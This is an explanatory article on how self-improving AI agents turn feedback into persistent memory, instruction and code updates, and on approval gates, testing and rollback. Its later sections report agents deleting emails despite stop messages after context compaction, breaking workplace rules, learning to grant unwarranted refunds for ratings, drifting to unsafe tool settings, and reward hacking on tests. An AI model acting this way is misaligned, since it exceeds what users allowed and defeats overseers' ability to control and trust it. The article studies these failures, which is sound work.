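# Human Review and Automated Adaptation in Self-Improving AI Systems: When Approval Helps and When It Becomes a Risk

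## What a governed feedback loop is

A governed feedback loop is a process that turns evidence from an AI agent's work into persistent updates, which are changes that later runs inherit, with rules on who or what may accept each one. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over several steps, using tools to do things such as run commands, search files or edit customer records. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed after release, so the agent will probably repeat its mistakes. Over the past few years, developers have worked around this by letting agents make persistent updates, such as keeping notes, rewriting their own instructions, saving procedures that worked and editing the code around the model.

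The idea is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that held its own problem-solving rules as data it could rewrite and test. EURISKO worked largely because its user read the output and threw out the bad rules. The Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, lets a program rewrite its own code only when it can prove mathematically that the rewrite is an expected improvement. Most current systems fall between relying on a person to accept changes and requiring a proof.

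Mukesh Bansal, who runs the vendor NuPlay AI, gave an example in Hindustan Times in September 2026. A retailer's support agent receives a return request for a damaged item, classifies it as a change of mind and applies the wrong refund policy. A human colleague catches the error and corrects the case. Weeks later, another customer sends a nearly identical claim, and the agent makes the same mistake because the correction changed only the first case.

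Suppose the agent had kept the correction and proposed a rule for itself: when a customer mentions damage, apply the damaged-goods policy and refund in full. Is that a good rule, and who should decide?

### The stages of the loop

The loop begins with evidence of a failure. In the refund case, the evidence is the colleague's correction and the trace, which records what the agent read, which tools it called and what it answered. The trace should also record the agent's version. Kargwal's *Self-improving agents*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Arize, argues that without version records a team cannot reliably tie a later failure to the memory, instruction or code change that caused it. The evidence can also come from a program. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system in which a program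 scores every turn of the agent's work and posts a notice when the scores stall or drop.

The next step is diagnosis, which is easy to skip. The agent may have ignored the customer's photo, found the wrong page of the returns policy, or read the right page and found it ambiguous. In that last case, the policy needs fixing, not the agent.

Then a person or a system drafts a change. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* gives a full example using an agent that reviews a fictional company for a possible buyer. Over five recorded runs, the loop gathers comments from people and a model and turns them into tests that developers can rerun. It then ranks possible changes to the agent's instructions, tools and checks, and writes a file that a coding agent can implement. Google's *Auto Memory* describes a more modest version in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A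 background process reads transcripts of sessions that have been idle for at least three hours, looks for recurring facts and procedures, and drafts notes or reusable procedures. It puts the drafts in an inbox and cannot change the live memory files. Many runs produce nothing.

Testing means running the current agent and the changed agent on the same cases. These should include the claim that went wrong, but claims that went right matter as much, because a change that fixes one thing can damage something that used to work. This is called collateral regression, and Tayebati and colleagues found it in 211 of the 383 proposals that their replay tests rejected.

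At the approval gate, someone or something accepts or rejects the change. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the gate as a formula:

*z*(t+1) = Apply(*z*(t), *u*) if Gate(*u*; *v*, *p*, *ρ*) = 1, and *z*(t+1) = *z*(t) otherwise.

Here *z* is the agent's stored state and *u* is the proposed update. The gate takes *v*, the evidence from testing; *p*, a record of the update's source and the authority behind it; and *ρ*, the scope in which the update may apply, such as one user or a whole company. If the gate returns 1, the update is applied; otherwise the agent stays as it was.

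The formula separates things that people tend to run together. A refund rule might pass its tests but come from an employee who has no say over refund policy. It might also suit one shop and be wrong for the rest of the chain. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an update's local success is evidence that it is useful, but not permission to reuse it more broadly. The strictness of the gate also matters, because a permissive gate lets stale and conflicting rules pile up, as Zhou and colleagues note, while a conservative one may discard good lessons.

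Release deploys the accepted change, either everywhere at once or as a staged release, which starts with a small share of users or machines. *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, favours gradual rollout because a bad automatic update would otherwise affect every deployed agent. It summarises its approach as "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime".

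Monitoring has to continue well past release. Floyd, in *Self-Improvement Is Release Engineering*, imagines a refund agent that proposes automatically approving any refund under a threshold. The rule does well on last month's resolved tickets because the test measures how fast the queue clears and how satisfied customers are the same day. Three weeks after release, chargebacks (card payments that customers dispute with their bank) are climbing. The mechanism is plausible, and even a careful reviewer would have missed the problem by looking only at those two measures. The feedback loop itself also needs monitoring, because AWS warns that feedback collection can fail silently, and the agent then stops improving.

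The last stage is rollback, which restores the version that was in force before the change. This can take more than deleting a line of text because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, search indexes and settings that depended on the update also have to be restored. Rollback doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as the refunds it paid out under a bad rule.

Different teams divide the loop into different stages. Tayebati and colleagues call theirs Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a cycle of collect, diagnose, revise and promote, with rollback and a record of each version's ancestry. The order is not strict either. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, a new rule takes provisional effect while it is being tested, because its effects can't be observed until it is in force. Both designs separate writing a change from deciding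 whether to keep it.

### Which changes last

Much of what looks like learning in an agent lasts only until the task ends. An agent may retry a failed command, criticise its own draft or look up a different document, and then start the next task exactly as it started the last one. Kargwal classes this as adaptation within a run. If the agent saves a note from its reflection for later runs to read, it has produced a candidate for a persistent update.

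Under Ren and colleagues' formal definition, self-improvement requires a durable change to at least one part of an agent's configuration, which they write as a pair (θ, Σ). Here θ is the model's weights, and Σ is the scaffold around the model, made up of its instructions, memory, tools and the control logic that connects them. A separate execution state *X* holds the current conversation and intermediate plans, and the system normally discards it when the task is over. Retrying and reflecting alter only *X*, so they do not count as self-improvement.

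For the refund agent the main kinds of persistent update would look like this:

| What changes | In the refund example | How far it reaches, and how to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A saved note that a cracked lid counted as damage | Tasks that retrieve the note; delete it |
| Instructions | A standing line: if the customer mentions damage, refund in full | Potentially every conversation; edit the text |
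| Skills | A written procedure: ask for a photo, check the delivery date, choose the policy | Cases where the agent uses the procedure; restore the old version |
| Code | A new branch in the program that routes refund requests | Every request that passes through it; revert the code |
| Weights | Further training on corrected cases | Potentially everything the agent does; restore an older copy of the model, losing whatever else changed with it |

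The kinds of update overlap. Ren and colleagues define a skill as any named update that the agent keeps and reuses, whether it is stored in a text file, a tool or even the weights. Zhou and colleagues catalogued coding products documented as of September 2026 and found persistent memory, skills and context in many of them, changes to the surrounding software in a few, and no product that publicly documents updating its deployed model's weights from a user's own repository. So most of the updates that a reviewer of such a product might see are text or code, which a person can at least read.

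A governed feedback loop is narrower than recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the process that generates its own improvements. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* distinguishes recursive self-improvement from "bounded self-improvement", in which a system helps turn experience into a tested, lasting change. The refund agent is an example of bounded self-improvement.

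### The argument for memory and approval

Practitioners sometimes argue for governed feedback loops on the grounds that a self-improving system without memory only collects suggestions, and that one that changes itself without approval is an operational risk.

1. A lesson that is not stored changes nothing.
2. A stored lesson changes behaviour for every later case.
3. Some lessons are wrong or harmful.
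4. So someone or something must approve them.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if the model's weights stay fixed, but its converse does not hold. Zhou and colleagues insist that storage alone is insufficient, because a note has no effect if the agent never retrieves it. Memory can raise an agent's success rate only when the agent reuses what it stored.

Premise 2 is too strong. A saved note affects only the tasks that bring it up, and even then the model may not follow it. According to its documentation, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code writes notes for itself from a user's corrections and loads them at the start of every conversation, but treats them as context rather than enforced configuration. A change to code comes much closer to affecting "every later case". Still, the argument needs only a weaker premise, which is surely right, that a bad rule can cost a refund each time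 a similar claim comes in, while a bad answer costs just one.

Few people would dispute premise 3, and the collateral regressions that Tayebati and colleagues measured support it. Chen and colleagues add the less obvious point that a lesson can be sound where the agent learned it but unsafe when the agent applies it more widely. For example, "When a customer mentions damage, refund in full" is correct for the cracked item but wrong for a customer who mentions a slightly dented box and wants to swap a blue kettle for a red one.

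People start to disagree at the conclusion, which is weaker than many of its supporters think because it does not specify who or what must approve a change. Bansal and Floyd both call for human review, but neither position follows from the four steps. Bansal holds that a human should validate every proposed change before it goes live, particularly in insurance claims, underwriting and credit. This is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must approve a change or action before it takes effect. Floyd likewise wants a person to have seen everything in live use and to be able to reverse it.

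An automated gate, run by tests, rules or another model, meets the argument's requirements equally well. In Tayebati and colleagues' experiment, the agent writes the rule and a separate program decides whether to keep it. When suitable past cases are available to replay, the program keeps the rule only if the measure that triggered the repair rises by at least 0.05 (scores run from 0 to 1) in at least one failed case and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case. The agent cannot edit the program or its test cases. OpenAI describes an arrangement in which a developer approves each change at first and the team can automate more as it comes to trust the tests. Gradient Flow would require a person only when the consequences are significant.

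The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the approver can tell good lessons from bad ones. An approver who accepts nearly everything adds a step and a false sense of safety. The argument also leaves out the harm caused by delay. While a correct refund rule waits for approval, the agent keeps misfiling damaged goods. Another omission is the option of accepting a change first and reversing it if it goes wrong. That seems reasonable for a note in one user's files, which the user can delete at any time, but much less so for a rule that pays out money.

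### Approving an action and approving an update

"Approval" can mean approving an action, such as refunding an order or running a command, or approving a persistent update, such as a rule the agent will follow from now on. Gemini CLI has both. By default, according to Google's *Core concepts*, the agent asks before it writes a file or runs a shell command. A second mode applies file edits without asking, and a third, called YOLO ("you only look once"), skips approval entirely. Updates in the Auto Memory inbox, a separate mechanism, take effect only after the user approves them. The two kinds of approval can still overlap. When a user explicitly tells the agent to remember something, the agent edits a memory file, and that edit is presumably subject to the action mode the user has chosen.

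The two decisions call for different knowledge. Someone approving a refund can look at the photo, the order and the customer's history, while someone approving a refund rule has to imagine customers who have not written in yet. Chen and colleagues describe how the same piece of information can be treated first as an observation, then as evidence, then as an instruction, and finally as a policy that controls which tools the agent may use. Each step gives the information more influence over later behaviour, and someone who approved only the original action has not agreed to any of these steps.

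Approving an update can also end the approval of individual actions. For example, anyone who accepts Floyd's rule for small refunds gives up the chance to review each one from then on.

Much of the evidence on how well people review agents concerns single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test in which people caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, but they were answering permission prompts in the middle of other work. It is unclear how far this result applies to persistent updates, which arrive less often and which a reviewer can set aside time to read. On the other hand, a careful reviewer would recognize a dangerous command but see nothing wrong with the refund rule.

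## How memory turns a correction into a lasting change

The practitioners first argue that self-improvement needs memory, but that leaves open how much an agent gains from it. A correction must pass through several steps before it changes a later answer, and it can be lost at any of them.

### From a complaint to a stored rule

Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* follows one correction from start to finish. Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, built a demonstration agent that answers questions about a retailer's sales. The company withheld three rules from the agent: revenue means net revenue, the fiscal year starts in February, and orders on a channel labelled INTERNAL are tests.

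A user asks how many orders there were in 2025. The agent answers 11,450, which wrongly includes 559 test orders. The right answer is 10,891. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes that the count looks too high.

That comment is nearly useless on its own because it gives neither the right number nor the source of the error. But the feedback has an ID that links it to the agent's trace, which includes the database query behind the answer. A language model condenses the comment and the trace into a draft lesson. The suspected cause is test orders, but the trace doesn't show whether the company wants to count them, so the draft leaves open the question of whether the order count should exclude certain channels.

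The owner of the sales data answers that INTERNAL rows are test orders and that the agent should exclude them from all metrics. This answer is broader than the question, which concerned only order counts. The broader rule is probably right, but it came from the owner's knowledge of the business, not from evidence of the failure.

Storing an approved lesson is easier than getting the agent to use it. Snowflake saves the lesson as a row in a table and builds a search index over the table. When a new question arrives, the agent searches the index and adds the relevant lessons to its prompt. Such searches commonly compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and return the closest few matches. The model still has to determine that the lesson applies and write its query accordingly. In the demonstration, a different user asks about orders from January through June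 2026. The agent answers 5,734 without the lesson and 5,451, the correct figure, with it.

Snowflake then asked this agent and an identical one without memory 33 new questions. Accuracy was 48% without the three lessons and 100% with them. Snowflake calls this a synthetic test, and its design favored the agent with memory. The company removed three facts and restored the same three as lessons, and the search had almost no chance of fetching a wrong or outdated lesson. Still, the result is good evidence that the mechanism works when a lesson supplies a fact otherwise unavailable to the model.

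A team can also write the lesson into a procedure that the agent always follows, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Segner (2026), in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, describes this at Warp, a company that makes tools for programmers. One of Warp's agents sorts and labels incoming reports. When it left off the label for reports that are ready for someone to write a specification, a maintainer commented on the report, explaining what the label was for and why it belonged there. A second agent, which runs on a schedule, collected such comments and proposed the smallest edit to the first agent's procedure that would cover them. After a person merges the edit, the first agent uses it on its next run. Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, prefers a little detailed feedback from an expert to a lot of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the ratings don't include reasons.

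### Where memory has helped

The most striking gains come from a research system that has no human in it at all. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, give a language model a running file of notes and let it edit the file as it works through a series of problems. In the simpler version, each problem involves two steps:

*y*(i) = Gen(*x*(i), *M*(i))

*M*(i+1) = Cur(*M*(i), *x*(i), *y*(i))

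The generator, Gen, answers problem *x*(i) using the current notes, *M*(i). The curator, Cur, which is the same model with a different prompt, then evaluates the answer and updates the notes by adding, rewriting or deleting material. It is never given the correct answer, so it has to rely on its own assessment of the solution. A second version retrieves the three most similar past problems, with the model's answers, and updates the notes before attempting the new problem.

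Suzgun and colleagues also ran a useful control, in which the model gets the improved instructions that come with the system but its notes stay empty. These are some of their results for the version with retrieval, in per cent correct:

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Better instructions, empty notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
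| AIME 2020–24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering, GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Early in a series of these puzzles, GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries every combination, then saved and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and barely improved. Memory therefore helped a great deal when the model found one method that solved every problem in the series, but an agent answering customers rarely has such a method.

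The control matters most on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Claude's score rose by about 34 points, but 23 of those came from better instructions. For GPT-4o, the notes added less than one point. Smaller models gained little, partly because they produced too few correct solutions worth saving.

Both models in the table date from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so the results are probably a poor guide to how much general problem-solving advice would help an agent today.

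*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant at the chip company NVIDIA that serves more than 30,000 employees and has about 800 active users a week. In three months, users gave it 495 thumbs-down. The team traced 26 of them to routing errors, in which the assistant sends a question to the wrong specialist component. A question about vacation days in Canada, for example, went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. From a sample of 250 complaints, the team estimated that about 16 more came from the assistant rephrasing questions badly. In one case, it expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", when RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services.

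NVIDIA stored both the routing and rephrasing corrections in model weights. For routing, the team trained a small Llama 3.1 model on a set of examples, some of them corrected. The small model matched the 96% accuracy of the model it replaced, which was about ten times larger, and cut the time per decision from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. For rephrasing, the team used four real mistakes as patterns for 5,000 artificial training examples, and accuracy on artificial test questions rose from 73.8% to 77.5%.

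After the repairs, the assistant handled both questions above correctly. But the routing repair made it faster and cheaper without raising its overall accuracy, and the rephrasing gain comes from questions that no employee asked. The two repairs also targeted less than a tenth of the complaints. Diagnosis was the bottleneck, because reading complaints by hand took too long to scale. When the team had a model look for routing errors instead, only 32 of the 140 cases it flagged were real. Llama 3.1 and the models in the table all date from 2024.

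### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that researchers usually test an agent by running it once on each task and reporting the share it solves. One run per task is not enough to tell a real gain from luck. Memory makes the problem worse, because a chance result in an early task can end up in the agent's notes and affect every later task.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* by running two published memory methods three times each. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks and puts all of them in the prompt. ReasoningBank saves short pieces of advice from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant. The main experiments used GPT-5-mini on benchmarks of website tasks, such as finding an order in a shop or a route on a map. Ye and colleagues gave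 the memory system the true outcome of each task, which is unavailable in most deployments.

They also changed the order of the tasks. The usual order on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 such jobs, runs roughly from easy to hard. An agent without memory passes about 75% of the tasks at the start and fewer than 40% after the first 150. A memory can therefore fill up with lessons from easy successes before the hard tasks arrive. Customers don't sort their requests like this, so Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two different ways. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

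| Benchmark and method | Usual order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, no memory | 54.8 | same | same |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, no memory | 54.9 | same | same |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

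On WebArena, ReasoningBank's gain in the usual order was 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.23. If memory made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 23% of the time. With three more runs, the gain stayed about the same and the p-value fell to 0.07, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard. In the shuffled orders, the agent scored about 4.5 points lower with ReasoningBank than with no memory.

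The original ReasoningBank experiments showed a gain of 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues ran the same model and found a gain of 2 points with the tasks in their usual order and a loss of 1 point with the tasks shuffled. The comparison is loose because the tasks and surrounding software differed, but much of the reported gain did not reappear. They suspect that memory helps less as models improve. Shuffling did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, however, where tasks also involve images.

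The notes partly explain this. Many recommended using an API, a direct connection between programs, although the agent could only use a browser. In another case, a map site failed to load, and the agent estimated a driving time from the straight-line distance. The grader marked the answer correct, so the agent saved the method as a note. The earlier in a run it saved this note, the more often it retrieved it in later tasks, which helps to explain why identical runs diverged. The spread between runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons, though with Gemini 2.5 Pro it grew in only 5 of 12.

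Giving the memory system more information, including the grading criteria and a warning against API advice, recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, and the rest is unexplained. No person approved any of these notes, and a reviewer who knew the agent had only a browser would have rejected the API advice. The study is therefore stronger evidence against storing notes without a good check than against memory itself.

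### Whether agents use what they retrieve

Suppose the lesson is correct, someone has approved it and the agent has retrieved it. Does the agent then use it?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by tampering with the memory and checking whether behaviour changed. They distinguish raw experience, the step-by-step record of an earlier attempt, from condensed experience, a short lesson drawn from such records. The distinction matters for approval because reviewers usually approve the condensed lesson. In four memory systems, including Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, they emptied the records, shuffled their steps or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted some of their words, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols.

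Tampering with the records usually hurt performance badly. On simulated household tasks, an agent built on the model Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time. Replacing its reference examples with irrelevant records cut that to 47.8%, while replacing its lessons with symbols left it at 77.6%. The newer GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the steps in its own past records were out of order, and changes to its lessons also had little effect. The pattern was weaker for factual questions, which models could often answer from their training, and neither form of memory mattered much there.

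The agents may have ignored the lessons only because they could rely on the records instead. ReasoningBank helps test this because it stores only lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence or format of a block of advice may help, whatever it says. That would be odd, and small differences here call for some caution because Ye and colleagues found that results on the same benchmark swing between runs.

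Zhao and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output in several Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence throughout, the records had a moderate and steady influence, and the agent's current attempt dominated in the later layers.

This is not enough evidence to conclude that agents ignore approved rules. The lessons in the published examples are generic, such as advice to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous, and a capable model would probably do that anyway. The corruption was also mild in places, leaving most of a sentence readable. Snowflake's rule about test orders is different, because if it were replaced with symbols, the agent would presumably go back to counting test orders. Similarly, telling the refund agent that "a cracked lid counts as damage" could change its answer, but telling it to "read the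 customer's message carefully" probably would not.

Agents also sometimes follow a lesson when they should not. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a customer asked what refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. A stored lesson advised against opening the order details if the total was already visible, so the agent reported the visible total of $2,126.32. The judge model failed this answer for leaving out part of the amount. Without the lesson, the agent opened the details of a cancelled order, reported $365.42 and passed. But another example in the same paper dates that order to May 2023, so the answer that passed seems to be about the wrong order.

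### Checking that an approved lesson works

An agent may ignore or misapply a correction stored in its memory, even after someone has approved the text. The team therefore has to measure the agent's behavior after approval to know whether the correction worked.

The agent's traces show whether later runs retrieved the lesson. To find out whether the lesson changed anything, a team can copy Snowflake's design and give the agent the same new questions with and without it. The team can also adapt Zhao and colleagues' tampering by replacing the lesson's text in the prompt with symbols. If the answers stay the same, the lesson's content probably doesn't affect how the agent answers those questions.

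The test questions have to be ones the lesson applies to. If cracked lids account for one return in a hundred, a perfect rule about them can raise the overall success rate by at most one point, which is less than the random variation between runs. On the 180 WebArena tasks that involve the code-hosting site GitLab, Ye and colleagues found a gap of 4.4 points between the best and worst of three identical runs without memory. A team that ran such a test once before approval and once after could easily see a 4-point improvement even if the lesson had no effect.

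Repeated runs need not be expensive. One run through all 812 WebArena tasks cost Ye and colleagues about $25 with GPT-5-mini, so three runs with a lesson and three without would cost roughly $150. That is a lot to spend on each small note but very little for a rule about paying out money. As the refund example shows, someone should also check the grader.

### Counting repeated comments

A team can also check whether people stop having to make the same correction. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes this measure at Salesforce, where an AI tool helps contributors write skills for agents. Contributors submit each skill as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before merging. Reviewers kept making the same comments about structure and naming, and each comment fixed only the skill under review.

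Salesforce now runs a weekly workflow that gathers these comments, groups the ones that make the same point and ranks the groups by frequency times severity. It then drafts limited edits to the tool's instructions for a person to review. If a comment appeared on five pull requests in one period and on none in the next, Sechdeva counts the lesson as learned. This has an advantage over checking the memory file because it measures the result in the work itself, and it takes almost no extra effort when people are reviewing the work anyway.

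Over six cycles, the workflow changed the instructions only twice, and three cycles stopped early for lack of new comments. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the tool was running out of things to fix. That may well be right, but a comment's absence is weaker evidence of learning when the comment was already rare. Salesforce requires at least 15 merged pull requests before a cycle runs. If reviewers would make a comment on one pull request in three, the chance that it fails to appear in 15 when nothing has changed is (2/3)^15, or about 0.2%, so its disappearance is strong evidence of learning. If they would make it on only one in 15, the chance is (14/15)^15, or about 36%, so its disappearance is very weak evidence.

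Comments can also stop because reviewers have started approving skills without reading them. Sechdeva accepts that rubber-stamped reviews leave nothing to learn from, but no one can tell from the number of comments alone when this has begun, because comments would also stop if the skills were perfect.

The measure does pick up common new faults. After the sixth cycle, Salesforce changed its formatting conventions, but the tool kept using the old ones. Reviewers flagged the outdated guidance on five pull requests, and the workflow found 10 recurring problems across 34 pull requests and corrected five of those problems. But that signal depended on people meeting the same mistake repeatedly. A refund rule that fails on one claim in 500 might never produce enough comments to register, however much each failure costs. To catch mistakes like that, a team needs a fixed set of difficult cases that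 it reruns after every change.

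## What goes wrong when changes take effect without approval

Practitioners also argue that a system that changes itself without approval is an operational risk. Some bad changes are easy to detect. A faulty software update can take services offline within minutes, as in the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages, and a team can often find what else a change broke by replaying old cases. Other failures in self-improving agents are much easier to miss, because the agent keeps finishing its tasks and may even score better than before. Whether approval would help depends on how the failure arises and what the approver can see.

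### When a remark becomes a rule

An agent can pick up a bad refund policy without anyone proposing it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that went through 100 rounds of conversation. The agent saved its past cases with the feedback they received and looked up relevant ones for each new request. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its answers stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

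That was one simulation with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, so the exact timing means little. But the same problem appeared in a larger test of seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. The models acted against the interests of the customer or the business in 71.8% of cases on average when they had the histories in memory, and in none when they didn't. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the rate to 51.4%. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

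This memory held records of past cases, not rules, so a reviewer would not have seen the rule "offer refunds to get good ratings", which any reviewer would reject. They would have seen a refund and a happy customer, and would have had to guess what the agent would later conclude from them.

Remembered personal preferences cause similar trouble. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) presents 105 scenarios in which an agent remembers something about a user's private life and then carries out an unrelated professional task. In one, the agent knows that the user skims novels and has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The merge calls for a comprehensive check, but the memory can lead the agent to choose a quick one. Across eight models, such memories pushed 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for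 neutral memories.

Dabas and colleagues also tested three widely used memory programs, which often stored a preference without its personal context, so a habit of skimming novels could become a general instruction to be quick.

To estimate how many real tools this might affect, researchers had a language model scan 6,062 publicly listed tools that agents can call. It flagged 608 of them, or 10%, as having settings that a stored preference could shift. The researchers then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If those rates hold for the whole list, roughly 840 tools are susceptible, more than the 608 flagged. In one test, memories of a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a code project public instead of private, although US health-privacy law covered the code. The tests used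 copies of the tools, so no real data leaked.

These results are a worst case, because an automated process refined each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. When Dabas and colleagues swapped the memories between scenarios, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Nobody has yet measured how often drift happens in ordinary use.

A person asked to approve the memory "the user prefers speed to thoroughness" might well say yes, because it is true. They can tell whether it would be applied too broadly only if the proposed memory states its scope.

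Procedures can lose their limits in the same way. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes skills that contain a reusable template from an earlier task without its safety boundary. For example, an agent might save an unsafe method under the label "monitoring" and reuse it when someone asks for ordinary monitoring.

### Rules that vanish from summaries

Agents can also lose rules they used to follow. In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) called a director of superintelligence at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to rush to the computer it was running on. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that the large inbox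 had triggered compaction and the agent had lost her original instruction in the process.

When a long task approaches the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once, the software around the agent can use compaction: it has a model summarise the history, discards the original and has the agent continue from the summary. This isn't strictly a persistent update, because the summary normally disappears when the task ends. But it changes the agent's instructions without anyone's approval, and on a task that runs for days the effect is much the same as that of a persistent update.

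*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the inbox task in 100 sessions with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same rise, from zero to 30%, in a broader experiment with seven models and nine workplace rules. Each session began with a rule, continued with a stretch of harmless work and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program then checked what the agent did. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the violation rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three judge models also checked 81 of the summaries.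 The agent broke the rule 40% of the time when the summary had lost it, and never when the summary had kept it.

The losses fell mostly on rules that a company makes for itself:

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 | 43 |
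| Deploy only in one region | 33 |
| Do not delete production data | 14 |
| Do not read secret keys | 10 |
| Do not reveal a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Do not turn off audit logging | 0 |

Because of their training, models tend to refuse the requests at the bottom of the table with or without a rule. Only a rule stops them from emailing an outside lawyer. A refund policy belongs with the rules at the top.

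Chen used a tight limit on the length of the summaries, which makes losses more likely. The violation rate was 7% with a 300-word limit and 28% with a 15-word limit. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used longer coding tasks and a prompt that explicitly asked the model to keep the user's constraints, but the models still lost some of them. On a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

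Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries lost 6% of the features users had asked for, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, but it can't learn from them what the user told it not to touch. In the benchmark tests, the timing of compaction made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a team that watches only scores could easily miss the loss. But the lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

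Human approval would be a clumsy remedy here because a reviewer would have to notice a sentence missing from a summary, and the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest limit that Salle and colleagues tested. Chen tried the simpler approach of keeping the rules outside the summary and reinserting them word for word after each compaction. Violations fell to zero, and in a separate test the agents completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had less success when they only repeated the instruction in the next message, which cut the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason is that some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Deciding which rules to protect still deserves a person's attention.

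### Higher scores and worse work

An automated gate that checks only one score will accept any change that raises it, including changes that don't improve the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) measured it in coding agents that repeatedly optimised programs against a public set of tests, while the researchers held back a second, more realistic set. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

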